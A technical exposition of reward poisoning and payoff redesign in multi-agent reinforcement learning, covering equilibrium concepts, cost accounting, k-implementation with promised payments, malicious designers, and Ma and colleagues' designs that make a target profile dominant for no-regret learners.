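# Reward poisoning and game redesign that install a chosen equilibrium in multi-agent reinforcement learning

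## Games, learners and what an outsider can change

Reward poisoning and game redesign both mean changing a game's payoffs from outside, so that players who learn from those payoffs settle on joint behaviour (the target) that an outside party (the designer) chose in advance. The players are usually computer programs in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs act in a shared environment and each adjusts what it does to collect more reward. Some designers mean well, such as one who subsidises volunteers so that everybody volunteers. Others are attackers, who might corrupt the historical prices from which trading programs learn. *Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing* (Ma, Wu and Zhu, 2021) treats both cases together because the mathematical question is the same.

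### Equilibria in a single table

The police hold two prisoners in separate rooms. Each can stay silent or confess. For each pair of choices, the table shows how many years each prisoner serves, with the first prisoner's years listed first.

| | Second stays silent | Second confesses |
|---|---|---|
| First stays silent | 2, 2 | 5, 1 |
| First confesses | 1, 5 | 4, 4 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma, with the losses that Ma and colleagues use. A loss is a reward with its sign reversed, so two years in prison count as a reward of −2.

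In general, a game has n players with A actions each, so there are Aⁿ joint actions, or profiles. Each profile gives each player one reward. The prisoners' table has four profiles and eight rewards. A game with ten players and two actions each has 1,024 profiles and 10,240 rewards, which matters to a designer who is penalized for changing them. Rewards lie within [−b, b]. T is the number of rounds in a repeated game, and H is the number of periods in a game that unfolds over time.

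In the prisoner's dilemma, confessing shortens a prisoner's sentence by a year whatever the other prisoner does: from 2 years to 1 if the other stays silent, and from 5 to 4 if the other confesses. An action is strictly dominant if it beats every alternative whatever the other players do. A weakly dominant action never does worse than an alternative but may tie. If every player has a dominant action, those actions together form a dominant strategy equilibrium. Here both prisoners confess and serve 4 years, though each would serve only 2 if both stayed silent. The margin, written ι (iota), is the smallest amount by which the target action must beat its alternatives, and in this game confessing beats silence by one year.

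A Nash equilibrium is a weaker condition, requiring only that no player can gain by deviating alone while the others keep to the profile. Joint silence is not a Nash equilibrium, since a prisoner who deviates cuts their sentence from 2 years to 1. Joint confession is a strict Nash equilibrium, because a prisoner who deviates alone does strictly worse, serving 5 years instead of 4.

One change to the table shows the difference between dominance and strict Nash equilibrium. If the sentence for a lone confessor rises from 1 year to 3, joint silence becomes a strict Nash equilibrium, because a prisoner who deviates serves 3 years instead of 2. Joint confession remains one too, because a prisoner who deviates from it serves 5 years instead of 4. Neither action is dominant, since the better choice depends on what the other prisoner does. There is also a third, mixed equilibrium, in which each prisoner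 decides by tossing a fair coin. Against a coin-tosser, silence and confession both lead to an average sentence of 3.5 years. This equilibrium is not strict, because a prisoner who deviates does no worse.

Players who learn by repetition may end up in an even looser kind of equilibrium, because their choices can become correlated. In this setting, a mediator draws an action profile from a known distribution and privately tells each player which action to take. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action and ignoring the advice. For example, the mediator might toss a coin and recommend that both prisoners stay silent on heads and both confess on tails. This is a coarse correlated equilibrium in the altered table, where following the advice leads to an average of 3 years in prison and either fixed action leads to 3.5.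 It is not one in the original table, where a prisoner who always confesses expects only 2.5 years. The only coarse correlated equilibrium in the original table is for both prisoners always to confess, because a prisoner advised to stay silent with probability p would save p years on average by committing to confess.

*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) shows how permissive coarse correlated equilibrium is, using a version of rock-paper-scissors with heavy penalties for ties. The mediator picks at random between scissors against paper and paper against scissors. A player told to play paper knows it will lose and would rather play rock. This is still a coarse correlated equilibrium, because the definition only considers commitments made before the advice arrives, and always playing rock earns 0 on average, the same as obeying. Requiring that no player can gain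 by deviating after hearing the advice gives the narrower correlated equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse one.

### Games over several states and periods

A Markov game links several payoff tables, one for each state and period. In each period h, the players are in some state s and choose a joint action a. Player i receives the reward $R_{i,h}(s,a)$, and the game moves to a next state s′ with probability $P_h(s'\mid s,a)$. A policy π assigns every player an action for each state and period.

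Because an action now affects the state later, the immediate reward is a poor guide to what a player should do. The Q function adds the future. Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2023), in *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compute it backwards from the last period, where it equals the reward:

$$Q^{\pi}_{i,H}(s,a)=R_{i,H}(s,a)$$

$$Q^{\pi}_{i,h}(s,a)=R_{i,h}(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,a)\,Q^{\pi}_{i,h+1}\big(s',\pi_{h+1}(s')\big)$$

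Player i's Q value for the joint action a is what the player gets now, plus what it can expect to get afterwards if everybody follows π from the next period on. For a given state and period, the Q values form a table like the prisoners' table, called the stage game.

Suppose the police question the prisoners on two days. If both stay silent on the first day, the original table applies again on the second. Otherwise the second day begins in a harsher state, with 3 years added to every entry. Confession dominates on the second day in both states, and costs each prisoner 4 years in the ordinary state and 7 in the harsh one. Adding these to the first day's sentences gives the first day's stage game:

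| | Second stays silent | Second confesses |
|---|---|---|
| First stays silent | 6, 6 | 12, 8 |
| First confesses | 8, 12 | 11, 11 |

Joint silence on the first day is now a strict Nash equilibrium, even though the first day's sentences have not changed. (Joint confession is also one, because a prisoner who switched to silence alone would serve 12 years instead of 11.) A designer can therefore shift behaviour in one period by changing rewards in a later one.

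A policy is a Markov perfect equilibrium if it prescribes a Nash equilibrium in every stage game, including those that play never reaches. Prisoners who stay silent on the first day never see the harsh state, yet their policy must still prescribe confession there. Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2023) consider only Markov perfect equilibria in *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games*. They regard the other Nash equilibria as unrealistic for learning programs because those equilibria depend on players committing themselves to behaviour in situations that never come up. The paper deals with two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. All equilibria of such a game have the same value, so its Q function does not depend on which equilibrium the players follow.

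Dominance carries over in the same way. A policy is an ι-strict Markov perfect dominant strategy equilibrium if

$$Q^{\pi}_{i,h}\big(s,(\pi_{i,h}(s),a_{-i})\big)\;\ge\;Q^{\pi}_{i,h}\big(s,(a_i,a_{-i})\big)+\iota$$

for every player i, period h, state s and alternative action $a_i$, and for every combination $a_{-i}$ of actions by the others. A game has at most one such policy.

### Two kinds of learner

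An offline learner receives a fixed dataset of past play and cannot try new actions. Each record holds a state, a joint action and the rewards that followed. The learner estimates each entry of the game from the matching records, usually by averaging the rewards, then solves the estimated game and plays the solution. More careful learners put a confidence interval around each estimate, which is wider when there are fewer records. The result depends heavily on coverage, meaning which combinations of state and joint action appear in the data. A designer who can only edit rewards cannot do so for combinations that are missing.

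Online learners play the game again and again and adjust as they go. Designers rarely assume that such players compute an equilibrium. They assume only that the players have little regret, which compares a player's total reward with that of its best fixed action in hindsight:

$$\text{Regret}_i(T)=\max_{a_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_i^t(a_i,a_{-i}^t)\;-\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_i^t(a_i^t,a_{-i}^t)$$

Here $r_i^t$ is player i's reward table in round t, which the designer may have changed, and $a^t$ is the joint action. Two prisoners who stay silent for 100 rounds serve 200 years each. Either one would have served only 100 years by confessing every round while the other stayed silent, so each has a regret of 100. As Ma and colleagues point out, the formula holds the other players' choices fixed, although they would have reacted. For Markov games, *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement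 Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2023) defines regret against the best fixed policy and sums it over episodes, where an episode is one run through the H periods.

A no-regret learner's regret grows more slowly than T, so its regret per round shrinks to zero. One simple procedure that achieves this is exponential weights, which keeps a weight for each action, multiplies it by a larger factor the more that action would have earned in the last round, and picks actions at random in proportion to their weights. The randomness is essential because an opponent who can predict the next action can make sure it earns nothing. Hartline bounds the expected regret per round of this procedure by $2w\sqrt{\ln A/T}$, where w is the width of the range of rewards. For the prisoners, w is 4, and after 10,000 rounds the bound is about 0.07 years. This bound applies when the learner sees after each round what every action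 would have earned. Learners with bandit feedback see only the reward of the action they took, and for them the best bound Hartline cites comes to about 0.12 years.

Players have no regret exactly when the distribution of their joint actions over all rounds is a coarse correlated equilibrium. For players with some regret, *On the Complexity of Computing Sparse Equilibria* (2023) states that average play is a coarse correlated equilibrium up to an error equal to the largest regret of any player divided by T, the number of rounds. In the original prisoners' table, every silent round adds exactly one year of regret, so a prisoner whose regret averages 0.07 years per round has stayed silent in 7 per cent of rounds.

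### Why several learners are harder to steer than one

A single learner always has a deterministic optimal policy, and the designer only needs to make the target policy clearly better than every alternative. Several learners may face many equilibria with very different outcomes. In the altered prisoners' table, joint silence is an equilibrium, but that doesn't guarantee the prisoners will reach it. The table is structured like a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is worthwhile only if everyone does it. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2026) traces learners in a stag hunt from four starting points. The learners end up at the worse equilibrium from three of them and reach the better one only from the point that starts close to it.

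The target therefore has to be the only outcome that the learners can reach. *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2024) requires the target to be the unique equilibrium so that players will find it whichever method they use to solve the game. In two-player zero-sum games, a strict Nash equilibrium is always the only one, but the prisoners' game is not zero-sum, so a strict equilibrium there need not be unique.

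Making the target the unique Nash equilibrium may not be enough when the agents are online learners. Liu and Lai note that standard algorithms may converge to any approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. If the target is never played in one of these equilibria, the learners may settle on it, and the number of off-target actions then grows in proportion to the length of play. The designer therefore has to remove such equilibria too.

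Treating each player as a separate learner does not avoid the difficulty, and it can lead a designer to change rewards unnecessarily. Wu and colleagues' 2023 work on offline poisoning gives an example with two players and two actions. A player's first action earns 3 or 1, depending on what the other player does, and the second earns 2 or 0 in the same cases. The first action always earns one more, so it is dominant, and a designer who wants it played need not change anything. But if the records omit the other player's action, the first action can look worse. Its average reward will be near 1 if it was mostly played in the unfavourable case, while the second action's average will be near 2 if it was mostly played in the favourable one. A designer who poisons each player's data separately would then change rewards to correct a problem that the joint data does not have.

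### What the designer changes, and how to count the cost

Designers intervene at different points. Against offline learners, they edit the rewards in the dataset before the learners see it. They can also change the rules openly, as in the 2024 work of Wu and colleagues, where the designer gives the players the exact modified payoffs, which leaves nothing to estimate. A third option is to change live rewards round by round. The attacker Liu and Lai describe does this unnoticed, from between the players and the environment, and can also override the players' actions.

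It also matters whether the designer can penalize players as well as reward them. Zhang and colleagues allow only payments to the players, while Ma and colleagues let the designer raise or lower losses, and redesign the prisoners' table so that silence dominates. Suppose the designer wants both prisoners to stay silent, but a lone confessor serves 1 year while each prisoner in a silent pair serves 2. A designer who can only reward must take at least a year off each silent prisoner's sentence in every round that both stay silent. If the designer can also penalize, it can instead lengthen the lone confessor's sentence, which nobody serves once both prisoners stay silent.

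Whether that longer sentence is free depends on the accounting. If r° is the original reward table and $r^t$ the changed one, the design cost of a round may count every changed entry or only the entries for the profile $a^t$ that the players chose:

$$\sum_a\lVert r^{\circ}(a)-r^t(a)\rVert\qquad\text{or}\qquad\lVert r^{\circ}(a^t)-r^t(a^t)\rVert$$

Raising the lone confessor's sentence from 1 year to 3 changes two entries by 2 years each. The total is 4 by the first count. By the second, it is 2 in a round in which exactly one prisoner confesses and 0 in any other round. Work on announced rules uses the first count, and work on live rewards mostly uses the second. Zhang and colleagues also limit the payments players actually receive, rather than those merely offered. In a dataset, every edited record counts, whether or not its actions are played in the future, so shifting the average of an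 entry with 100 records takes 100 times as much total change as shifting an entry with one record by the same amount. A threat that nobody triggers adds nothing to the second count, but it adds to the first in every action profile where the designer writes it down, and the number of profiles grows as Aⁿ for n players with A actions each.

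## Promised payments that make an outcome dominant

A designer who can pay players but never penalize them can still determine the outcome of a game, sometimes without paying anything. In *K-Implementation*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2004) worked out how much this costs. Their designer cannot change the rules or forbid actions. Before the players choose, it promises each of them money for certain combinations of actions, and it pays what it owes after seeing what they did.

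The paper assumes only that no player uses a dominated action, meaning one for which another action never does worse and sometimes does better. The players do not have to predict each other or agree on an equilibrium.

### The price of a single profile

Let $r^{\circ}_i(a)$ be player i's original reward for the profile a, and $v_i(a)\ge 0$ the payment promised to player i if the players choose a. The players then face the rewards $r^{\circ}_i(a)+v_i(a)$. The promises implement a target profile $a^{\dagger}$ if it is the only profile left once every player has discarded its dominated actions. The price k is the least that the designer must pay out in total when the players choose the target:

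$$k(a^{\dagger})=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{a_i}\Big[r^{\circ}_i(a_i,a^{\dagger}_{-i})-r^{\circ}_i(a^{\dagger})\Big]$$

Each term is the most that one player could gain by deviating alone from the target. It is never negative, because the maximum includes the target action.

To see why, note that the target action must dominate all of player i's other actions if it is to be the only one left. Promises attached to those other actions only make them harder to dominate, so the designer sets them to zero. The promise attached to the target action must then close the gap to the best alternative, whatever the others do:

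$$v_i(a^{\dagger}_i,a_{-i})\;\ge\;\max_{a_i}\Big[r^{\circ}_i(a_i,a_{-i})-r^{\circ}_i(a^{\dagger}_i,a_{-i})\Big]$$

When the others play their target actions, the right-hand side is player i's term in the price, so the designer cannot pay less than the sum of these terms. It can pay exactly that sum by promising each player their term when everybody else plays the target, and slightly more than the minimum in every other case. The extra amount makes the target action strictly better in at least one case, as dominance requires, but the designer never pays it because everybody plays the target.

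Every term is zero if a pure profile, in which no player randomizes, is a Nash equilibrium, and otherwise at least one term is positive. A designer can therefore implement a pure profile for free exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium.

With n players, the price is at most 2bn, because it has n terms and rewards within [−b, b] limit each term to 2b. The number of promises grows much faster, because each player needs one for every combination of the others' actions. Ten players with two actions each need 5,120 promises. If the target is a Nash equilibrium, one rule can cover them all by promising slightly more than 2b to any player who plays the target action while someone else does not. Nothing is paid when everyone plays the target. However, if the design cost counted every changed entry, this rule would cost more than 10,220b in the ten-player example, because it raises 5,110 rewards by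 more than 2b each.

### Keeping both prisoners silent

In the altered prisoners' table, the stag hunt in which a lone confessor serves 3 years, joint silence and joint confession are both Nash equilibria. Suppose the designer promises compensation worth 2 years to any prisoner who stays silent while the other confesses. With compensation subtracted from the sentences, the table becomes:

| | Second stays silent | Second confesses |
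|---|---|---|
| First stays silent | 2, 2 | 3, 3 |
| First confesses | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Silence is now better by a year whatever the other prisoner does, so both stay silent. The designer owes nothing, because the designer promised to pay a silent prisoner only if the other confessed.

The same method lets a designer choose between equilibria that favour different players. In Monderer and Tennenholtz's example, two agents each choose between a fast and a slow service provider. An agent earns 6 alone on the fast provider or 4 alone on the slow one, and sharing halves these amounts. The designer promises 10 to the first agent if both choose the fast provider, and 10 to the second if both choose the slow one. The fast provider is then dominant for the first agent and the slow one for the second, so they never share and the designer pays nothing.

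In the original prisoner's dilemma, each prisoner's term in the price is the year that confessing alone would save, so joint silence costs the designer 2. The designer promises each prisoner compensation worth 1 year if both stay silent, and again promises 2 years' worth to a prisoner who is silent alone:

| | Second stays silent | Second confesses |
|---|---|---|
| First stays silent | 1, 1 | 3, 1 |
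| First confesses | 1, 3 | 4, 4 |

Silence is as good as confession if the other prisoner stays silent, and better by a year if the other confesses. Prisoners who avoid dominated actions both stay silent, and the designer pays 2 every time they play.

The tie matters if the prisoners are no-regret learners. In the new table, one prisoner confessing while the other stays silent is also a Nash equilibrium. The confessor gets 1 either way, and the silent prisoner gets 3 instead of 4. Neither has any regret, so learners could stay there indefinitely while the designer keeps compensating the silent one. To rule this out, the designer must make silence strictly better by some margin ι, which raises the price to 2 + 2ι. For any target profile, the price with a margin is

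$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\Big\{0,\;\iota+\max_{a_i\neq a^{\dagger}_i}\big[r^{\circ}_i(a_i,a^{\dagger}_{-i})-r^{\circ}_i(a^{\dagger})\big]\Big\}$$

A strict Nash equilibrium still requires no payment as long as each player would lose at least the margin ι by deviating. In the stag hunt, joint silence meets this condition for any margin up to one year. An equilibrium with ties, where some player could deviate without loss, now requires payment.

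### Accepting any of several outcomes

A designer may accept any profile in some set. Its promised payments must then leave at least one profile undominated, and every undominated profile must be in the set. The cost is the most the designer could owe for any undominated profile. *Cost and Complexity of Harnessing Games with Payments* (Eidenbenz, Pignolet and colleagues, 2011) gives a game in which implementing any one of four profiles alone costs 11, while implementing the four as a set costs 2. The difference can be arbitrarily large.

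Finding the cheapest promises for a set of strategy profiles is much harder than applying the formula for one profile. Monderer and Tennenholtz claimed the problem is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the game. They also claimed to have a fast algorithm for exact implementation, which requires every profile in the set to remain undominated.

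Eidenbenz and colleagues found errors in both claims. The hardness proof translated logical formulas into games, and a price of 2 was supposed to be achievable only if the formula could be made true, but it was also achievable for some formulas that could not be made true. The fast algorithm sometimes raised payments unnecessarily, and in one game it returned a price of 5 where 3 was enough. Eidenbenz and colleagues could not repair the proof and left the hardness of both problems as a conjecture.

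Chen, Haydn and colleagues (2022) show in *Game Implementation* that the general problem is NP-hard even with two players and a designer whose budget is zero. They credit Deng, Tang and Zheng with a 2016 proof for six players. Exact implementation is also NP-hard for two players. The difficulty lies in choosing which acceptable action should dominate each unwanted one, because each choice affects which profiles survive and therefore which promises the designer may have to honour.

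With many players, the problem stays NP-hard even when each player has only two actions and a reward that depends on only three others. Eidenbenz and colleagues proposed an exact algorithm for games with few players and few actions. Chen and colleagues found a flaw in the algorithm and repaired it for a large class of games, though not for all. These difficulties do not affect a designer with a single target profile, who only has to compare each player's actions when the others play the target.

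### Designers who pay to do harm

The price formula compares a player's payoff at the target with what that player could get by deviating unilaterally. It does not include what the players would have received without the designer's intervention, so a designer can make everyone worse off without compensating anyone for the loss.

Eidenbenz, Oswald and colleagues (2007) believed *Manipulation in Games* was the first study of malicious designers who rely mainly on the credibility of their promises. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, each prison sentence is a year shorter than in the original table here, and the prisoners have a third option, admitting to the robbery. If either admits, both serve 4 years. Without a designer, they betray each other and serve 3 years each.

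The police chief wants both prisoners to admit. He promises to take 2 years off the sentence of a prisoner who admits while the other betrays him. He also promises that a prisoner who admits while the other stays silent will go free and receive a reward worth another year. Admitting is then better than betraying or staying silent if the other prisoner does either, and no worse if the other also admits. Both therefore admit, and each serves the full 4 years. This adds 2 years to their total time, and the chief never has to keep either promise because both apply only when one prisoner doesn't admit.

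Eidenbenz and colleagues call this a malicious leverage of 2. They measure it as the players' loss minus twice the designer's payments. The payments count twice because a malicious designer spends the money and also regards the players' gain from it as a loss.

This attack is less reliable against learners, because it also relies on a tie. Once one prisoner admits, the other serves 4 years whatever he does, so he may go on betraying without regret. The police would then have to take 2 years off the sentence of the prisoner who admits each time. To make joint admission the only outcome, they would have to take a little more time off each prisoner's sentence when both admit.

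An outside designer may also want to make money. *Game Manipulators* (2023) describes outsiders who extract fees by making offers that depend on the players' actions, which can leave the players worse off than in the original game.

The designer can also be one of the players. In *Internal Implementation*, Anderson, Shoham and Altman (2010) let one player commit before the game to paying the others for particular outcomes. In the original prisoner's dilemma, the first prisoner could promise to compensate the second for staying silent, with the equivalent of 1 year if the first confesses and 2 years if the first also stays silent. Silence then becomes weakly dominant for the second prisoner, while confession remains dominant for the first. The first prisoner serves 1 year and pays the equivalent of 1 more, for a total loss of 2 instead of 4. The second serves 5 years and receives 1, for a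 net loss of 4, the same as before. The players' combined loss falls from 8 to 6 in this example, but Anderson and colleagues show that such commitments can also reduce total welfare by an arbitrarily large amount.

### When the promises fail

Free implementation depends on the players believing in payments they never receive. Suppose a prisoner in the stag hunt thinks the designer will keep its promise with probability q. If the other prisoner confesses, the expected loss is 5 − 2q years from silence and 4 years from confession, so silence is better only if q is above one half. If the designer promised a payment worth 10 years instead of 2, q would only need to exceed one tenth.

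Larger promised payments give the players a reason to collude, which Eidenbenz and colleagues assume they don't do. If the promised payment is worth 10 years, the prisoners could agree that one will confess and the other stay silent. They would serve 8 years between them and collect 10, which is better than serving 4, provided they can share the money. Similarly, the two agents choosing a service provider could agree to both take the fast one. They would earn 6 and collect 10, compared with a total of 10 when they choose different providers.

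The designer must also know the game. Monderer and Tennenholtz give an example in which a player privately learns which of two games it is in, and the designer wants action A in the first game and action B in the second. In the first game, A earns 7 less than B, so the promise for A must exceed the promise for B by at least 7. In the second game, B earns 1 less than A, so the promise for B must exceed the promise for A by at least 1. The designer sees only the action and must make the same promises in both games, so it cannot meet both conditions with any budget.

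Promises that depend on actions also require the designer to find out what the players did. *Payment Schemes from Limited Information with Applications in Distributed Computing* (Schwartzbach, 2021) shows that a payer who receives only probabilistic evidence can bring about any desired set of payoffs only if that evidence essentially reveals the whole course of play. Randomized targets require even more information, because a single action does not reveal the probabilities the player used to choose it. Monderer and Tennenholtz extend the zero-price result to mixed equilibria for a designer who can read the players' algorithms, such as an administrator who runs programs that users submit.

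Finally, the players must be able to work out what each action would earn under the promises. A program that reads the announced table can do this. A learner with bandit feedback sees only the rewards it receives, so it discovers the stag-hunt promise only by staying silent while the other prisoner confesses. The designer has to pay each time that happens, so the implementation is free only after both prisoners have settled on silence.

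## Changing the payoffs of a repeated game with no-regret players

Promised payments work on players who can read the promises, but Ma and colleagues design for players who cannot. These players start without knowing the game, receive only bandit feedback, and don't see each other's losses or actions. The designer knows the whole original game and can both tax and subsidise the players.

Each round starts with the designer fixing a table of losses $\ell^t$, which may differ from the original table ℓ°. The players then choose a profile $a^t$, and player i receives the loss $\ell^t_i(a^t)$. The design cost counts only the chosen entries, and in each round it is at most

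$$\eta\,\lVert \ell^{\circ}(a^t)-\ell^t(a^t)\rVert_p$$

where η is a price per unit of change and p determines how the changes to different players' losses combine. With p = 1 they simply add up. With a very large p, only the largest one counts.

The designer wants the players to play the target profile a† in all but a vanishing share of the T rounds, at a total cost that grows more slowly than T. The designer assumes only that each player's expected regret is $O(T^{\alpha})$ for some α below 1.

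### A fixed table that makes the target dominant

All changed losses must stay between L and U, the smallest and largest losses in the original game, so that they still make sense to the players. Suppose every player's loss at the target is at least ρ away from both limits, and let d(a) be the number of players who play their target action in profile a. The designer can then use the same table in every round:

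$$\ell_i(a)=\begin{cases}\ell^{\circ}_i(a^{\dagger})-\left(1-\dfrac{d(a)}{n}\right)\rho & \text{if } a_i=a^{\dagger}_i\\[2ex] \ell^{\circ}_i(a^{\dagger})+\dfrac{d(a)}{n}\,\rho & \text{if } a_i\neq a^{\dagger}_i\end{cases}$$

The interior design of Ma and colleagues starts from each player's original loss at the target. It lowers this loss if the player plays the target action, and the reduction is larger when fewer of the others comply. If the player deviates, it raises the loss, and the increase is larger when more of the others comply.

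To check that the target action is dominant, suppose k of the other players comply. If player i complies as well, then d = k + 1 and the discount is (1 − (k+1)/n)ρ. If player i deviates, then d = k and the surcharge is kρ/n. Deviating therefore costs player i an extra

$$\frac{k}{n}\rho+\left(1-\frac{k+1}{n}\right)\rho=\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\rho$$

The number k cancels, so the target action is better than any other by the same margin whatever the other players do. The margin is ρ/2 for two players and approaches ρ as n grows. It would be zero with a single player, so the formula works only for two or more.

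When all n players comply, d = n and the discount is zero, so the losses at the target do not change. In every other profile, the d players who comply each gain (n − d)ρ/n and the n − d who deviate each lose dρ/n. Both totals are d(n − d)ρ/n, so the discounts and surcharges cancel out and a zero-sum game remains zero-sum.

### The prisoner's dilemma, redesigned

Ma and colleagues imagine a mafia boss who wants both prisoners to stay silent. Sentences in the original table run from 1 to 5 years, and if both prisoners stay silent, each serves 2. Those 2 years are one above the minimum, so ρ can be at most 1. With ρ = 1, if only one prisoner stays silent, that prisoner serves 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 years and the one who confesses serves 2 + 0.5 = 2.5.

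If both confess, the formula gives 2 years each. This is a pointless change, because the original sentence of 4 years already makes confession less attractive. Ma and colleagues therefore add a step they call thresholding, in which the designer keeps the original loss wherever it favours the target more than the formula does:

$$\ell_i(a)=\begin{cases}\min\left\{\ell^{\circ}_i(a^{\dagger})-\left(1-\frac{d(a)}{n}\right)\rho,\;\ell^{\circ}_i(a)\right\} & \text{if } a_i=a^{\dagger}_i\\[1.5ex] \max\left\{\ell^{\circ}_i(a^{\dagger})+\frac{d(a)}{n}\rho,\;\ell^{\circ}_i(a)\right\} & \text{if } a_i\neq a^{\dagger}_i\end{cases}$$

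The result is this table:

| | Second stays silent | Second confesses |
|---|---|---|
| First stays silent | 2, 2 | 1.5, 2.5 |
| First confesses | 2.5, 1.5 | 4, 4 |

Silence is now better by half a year if the other prisoner stays silent, and by 2.5 years if the other confesses. Thresholding can only widen the margin and reduce the cost, but a zero-sum game may not stay zero-sum.

Ma and colleagues calculate that, with p = 1 and η = 1, the designer's cost is (5 − 1.5) + (2.5 − 1) = 5 in a round where exactly one prisoner confesses. The cost is zero in all other rounds.

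### The volunteer's dilemma, redesigned

In the volunteer's dilemma, one volunteer is enough to benefit everyone. Volunteers have a loss of 0, and players who do not volunteer gain 1 if somebody else does. If nobody volunteers, everyone loses 10. In every pure Nash equilibrium, one player volunteers and the rest free-ride.

The designer wants all three players to volunteer. Losses run from −1 to 10 and the target loss is 0, so ρ can again be 1. Suppose one of the other two players volunteers. A player who joins in makes d = 2 and gets a discount of 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. A player who refuses leaves d = 1 and pays a surcharge of 1/3. The other entries follow in the same way, except that a player who refuses when nobody else volunteers keeps the original loss of 10, because the formula would reduce it to 0. Ma and colleagues arrive at these losses for each player:

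| | No other volunteers | One other volunteer | Two other volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer, originally | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Volunteer, redesigned | −2/3 | −1/3 | 0 |
| Refuse, originally | 10 | −1 | −1 |
| Refuse, redesigned | 10 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

A player's loss from volunteering is 2/3 lower than from refusing if anybody else volunteers, and 32/3 lower if nobody does. If two players volunteer and one refuses, the designer reduces each volunteer's loss by 1/3 and raises the refuser's from −1 to 2/3, at a cost of 7/3. If only one player volunteers, the cost is 10/3.

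In Ma and colleagues' example, the three players gain 2 in total when one volunteers and nothing when all three do. These payoffs do not support the paper's claim that the redesign improves social welfare, unless the extra volunteers benefit someone outside the game.

### Why misses and costs grow slowly

The players respond to the losses they receive, so their regret guarantee applies to the redesigned game. In that game, the target action is best for player i in every round, which also makes it the best fixed action in hindsight. Every round in which player i deviates adds exactly (1 − 1/n)ρ to its regret, or at least that much after thresholding. If $D_i$ is the number of rounds in which player i deviates, then

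$$\mathbb{E}[D_i]\;\le\;\frac{n}{(n-1)\rho}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\text{Regret}_i(T)\right]=O(T^{\alpha})$$

The players miss the target profile whenever at least one of them deviates. The number of missed rounds is therefore at most the sum of all the players' deviations:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{missed rounds}]\;\le\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}[D_i]\;\le\;\frac{n^2}{(n-1)\rho}\,O(T^{\alpha})=O(nT^{\alpha})$$

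The designer's cost is zero in rounds where the players choose the target actions, because the designer leaves those losses unchanged. In any other round, each player's loss changes by at most U − L, so the cost is at most $\eta\, n^{1/p}(U-L)$. Multiplying this bound by the expected number of such rounds gives a total expected cost of $O(\eta\, n^{1+1/p}\,T^{\alpha})$.

The total grows more slowly than T mainly because the target's own payoff is unchanged. If each round of joint silence added even a hundredth of a year to the total, it would reach about T/100 over T rounds, which eventually exceeds any multiple of $T^{\alpha}$.

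The cost grows with the number of players for two reasons. More players means more chances that somebody deviates, which gives a factor of n, and more losses to change in a missed round, which gives a factor of $n^{1/p}$. With p = 1, the cost grows as n². It does not depend on the number of profiles, Aⁿ. However, large groups need much longer to settle. If α is 1/2, the bound on the share of missed rounds is proportional to n/√T, so ten times as many players need a hundred times as many rounds to reach the same bound.

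Ma and colleagues test the design on players who use EXP3.P, a version of exponential weights for bandit feedback. It estimates the value of each action from the rounds in which it took that action, and it occasionally picks actions at random to keep exploring. In a game, a player's losses depend on the other players, who may be reacting to what that player did earlier, and this makes expected regret harder to bound. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, prove a bound for EXP3.P that covers this case. Scaled to losses between L and U, it is

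$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{Regret}_i(T)\right]\le (U-L)\left(5.15\sqrt{TA\ln A}+\sqrt{\frac{TA}{\ln A}}\right)$$

This gives α = 1/2, so the designer's misses and costs both grow as √T.

### Targets whose losses are already extreme

The interior design requires the target's losses to be below the maximum allowed, so that the attacker can make the alternatives worse. Suppose an attacker wants the first prisoner to stay silent while the second confesses. The first prisoner then serves 5 years, the longest sentence in the table, and the attacker cannot make confession worse than silence without going outside the allowed range. The attacker can make silence the better choice only by reducing the sentence at the target, and has to do so in every round in which the prisoners play the target.

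Ma and colleagues solve this with a reduction that shrinks over time, which they call the boundary design. The designer first picks a loss for each player well inside the range, such as the midpoint between L and U, and applies the interior formula as if these were the losses at the target. This produces a source game, $\ell^{\text{source}}$, in which the target is dominant. The designer then blends it with a second game in which every profile has the target's original losses:

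$$\ell^t(a)=w_t\,\ell^{\text{source}}(a)+(1-w_t)\,\ell^{\circ}(a^{\dagger}),\qquad w_t=t^{\alpha+\epsilon-1}$$

The designer chooses ε between 0 and 1 − α, so the weight $w_t$ starts at 1 and slowly shrinks towards zero. The target action is always better than any other action by $(1-1/n)\rho\, w_t$.

In rock-paper-scissors, a win is a loss of −1, a tie is 0 and a defeat is 1. Ma and colleagues pick Rock against Paper as the target, so the first player should keep losing to the second. With α = 0.5, ε = 0.3 and ρ = 1, the first player faces these losses:

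| Round | Weight | Rock against Paper | Paper or Scissors against Paper | Rock against anything else | Paper or Scissors against anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

By the last row the first player is losing almost everything whatever it does, and Rock is better by only 0.02.

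The margin must not shrink too fast, or the players could deviate often without much regret. Over $T$ rounds, the weight never falls below $T^{\alpha+\epsilon-1}$, so each deviation adds at least $(1-1/n)\rho\,T^{\alpha+\epsilon-1}$ to a player's regret. Since each player's total regret is $O(T^{\alpha})$, each can deviate in at most $O(T^{1-\epsilon})$ rounds, and the group misses the target in at most $O(nT^{1-\epsilon})$ rounds.

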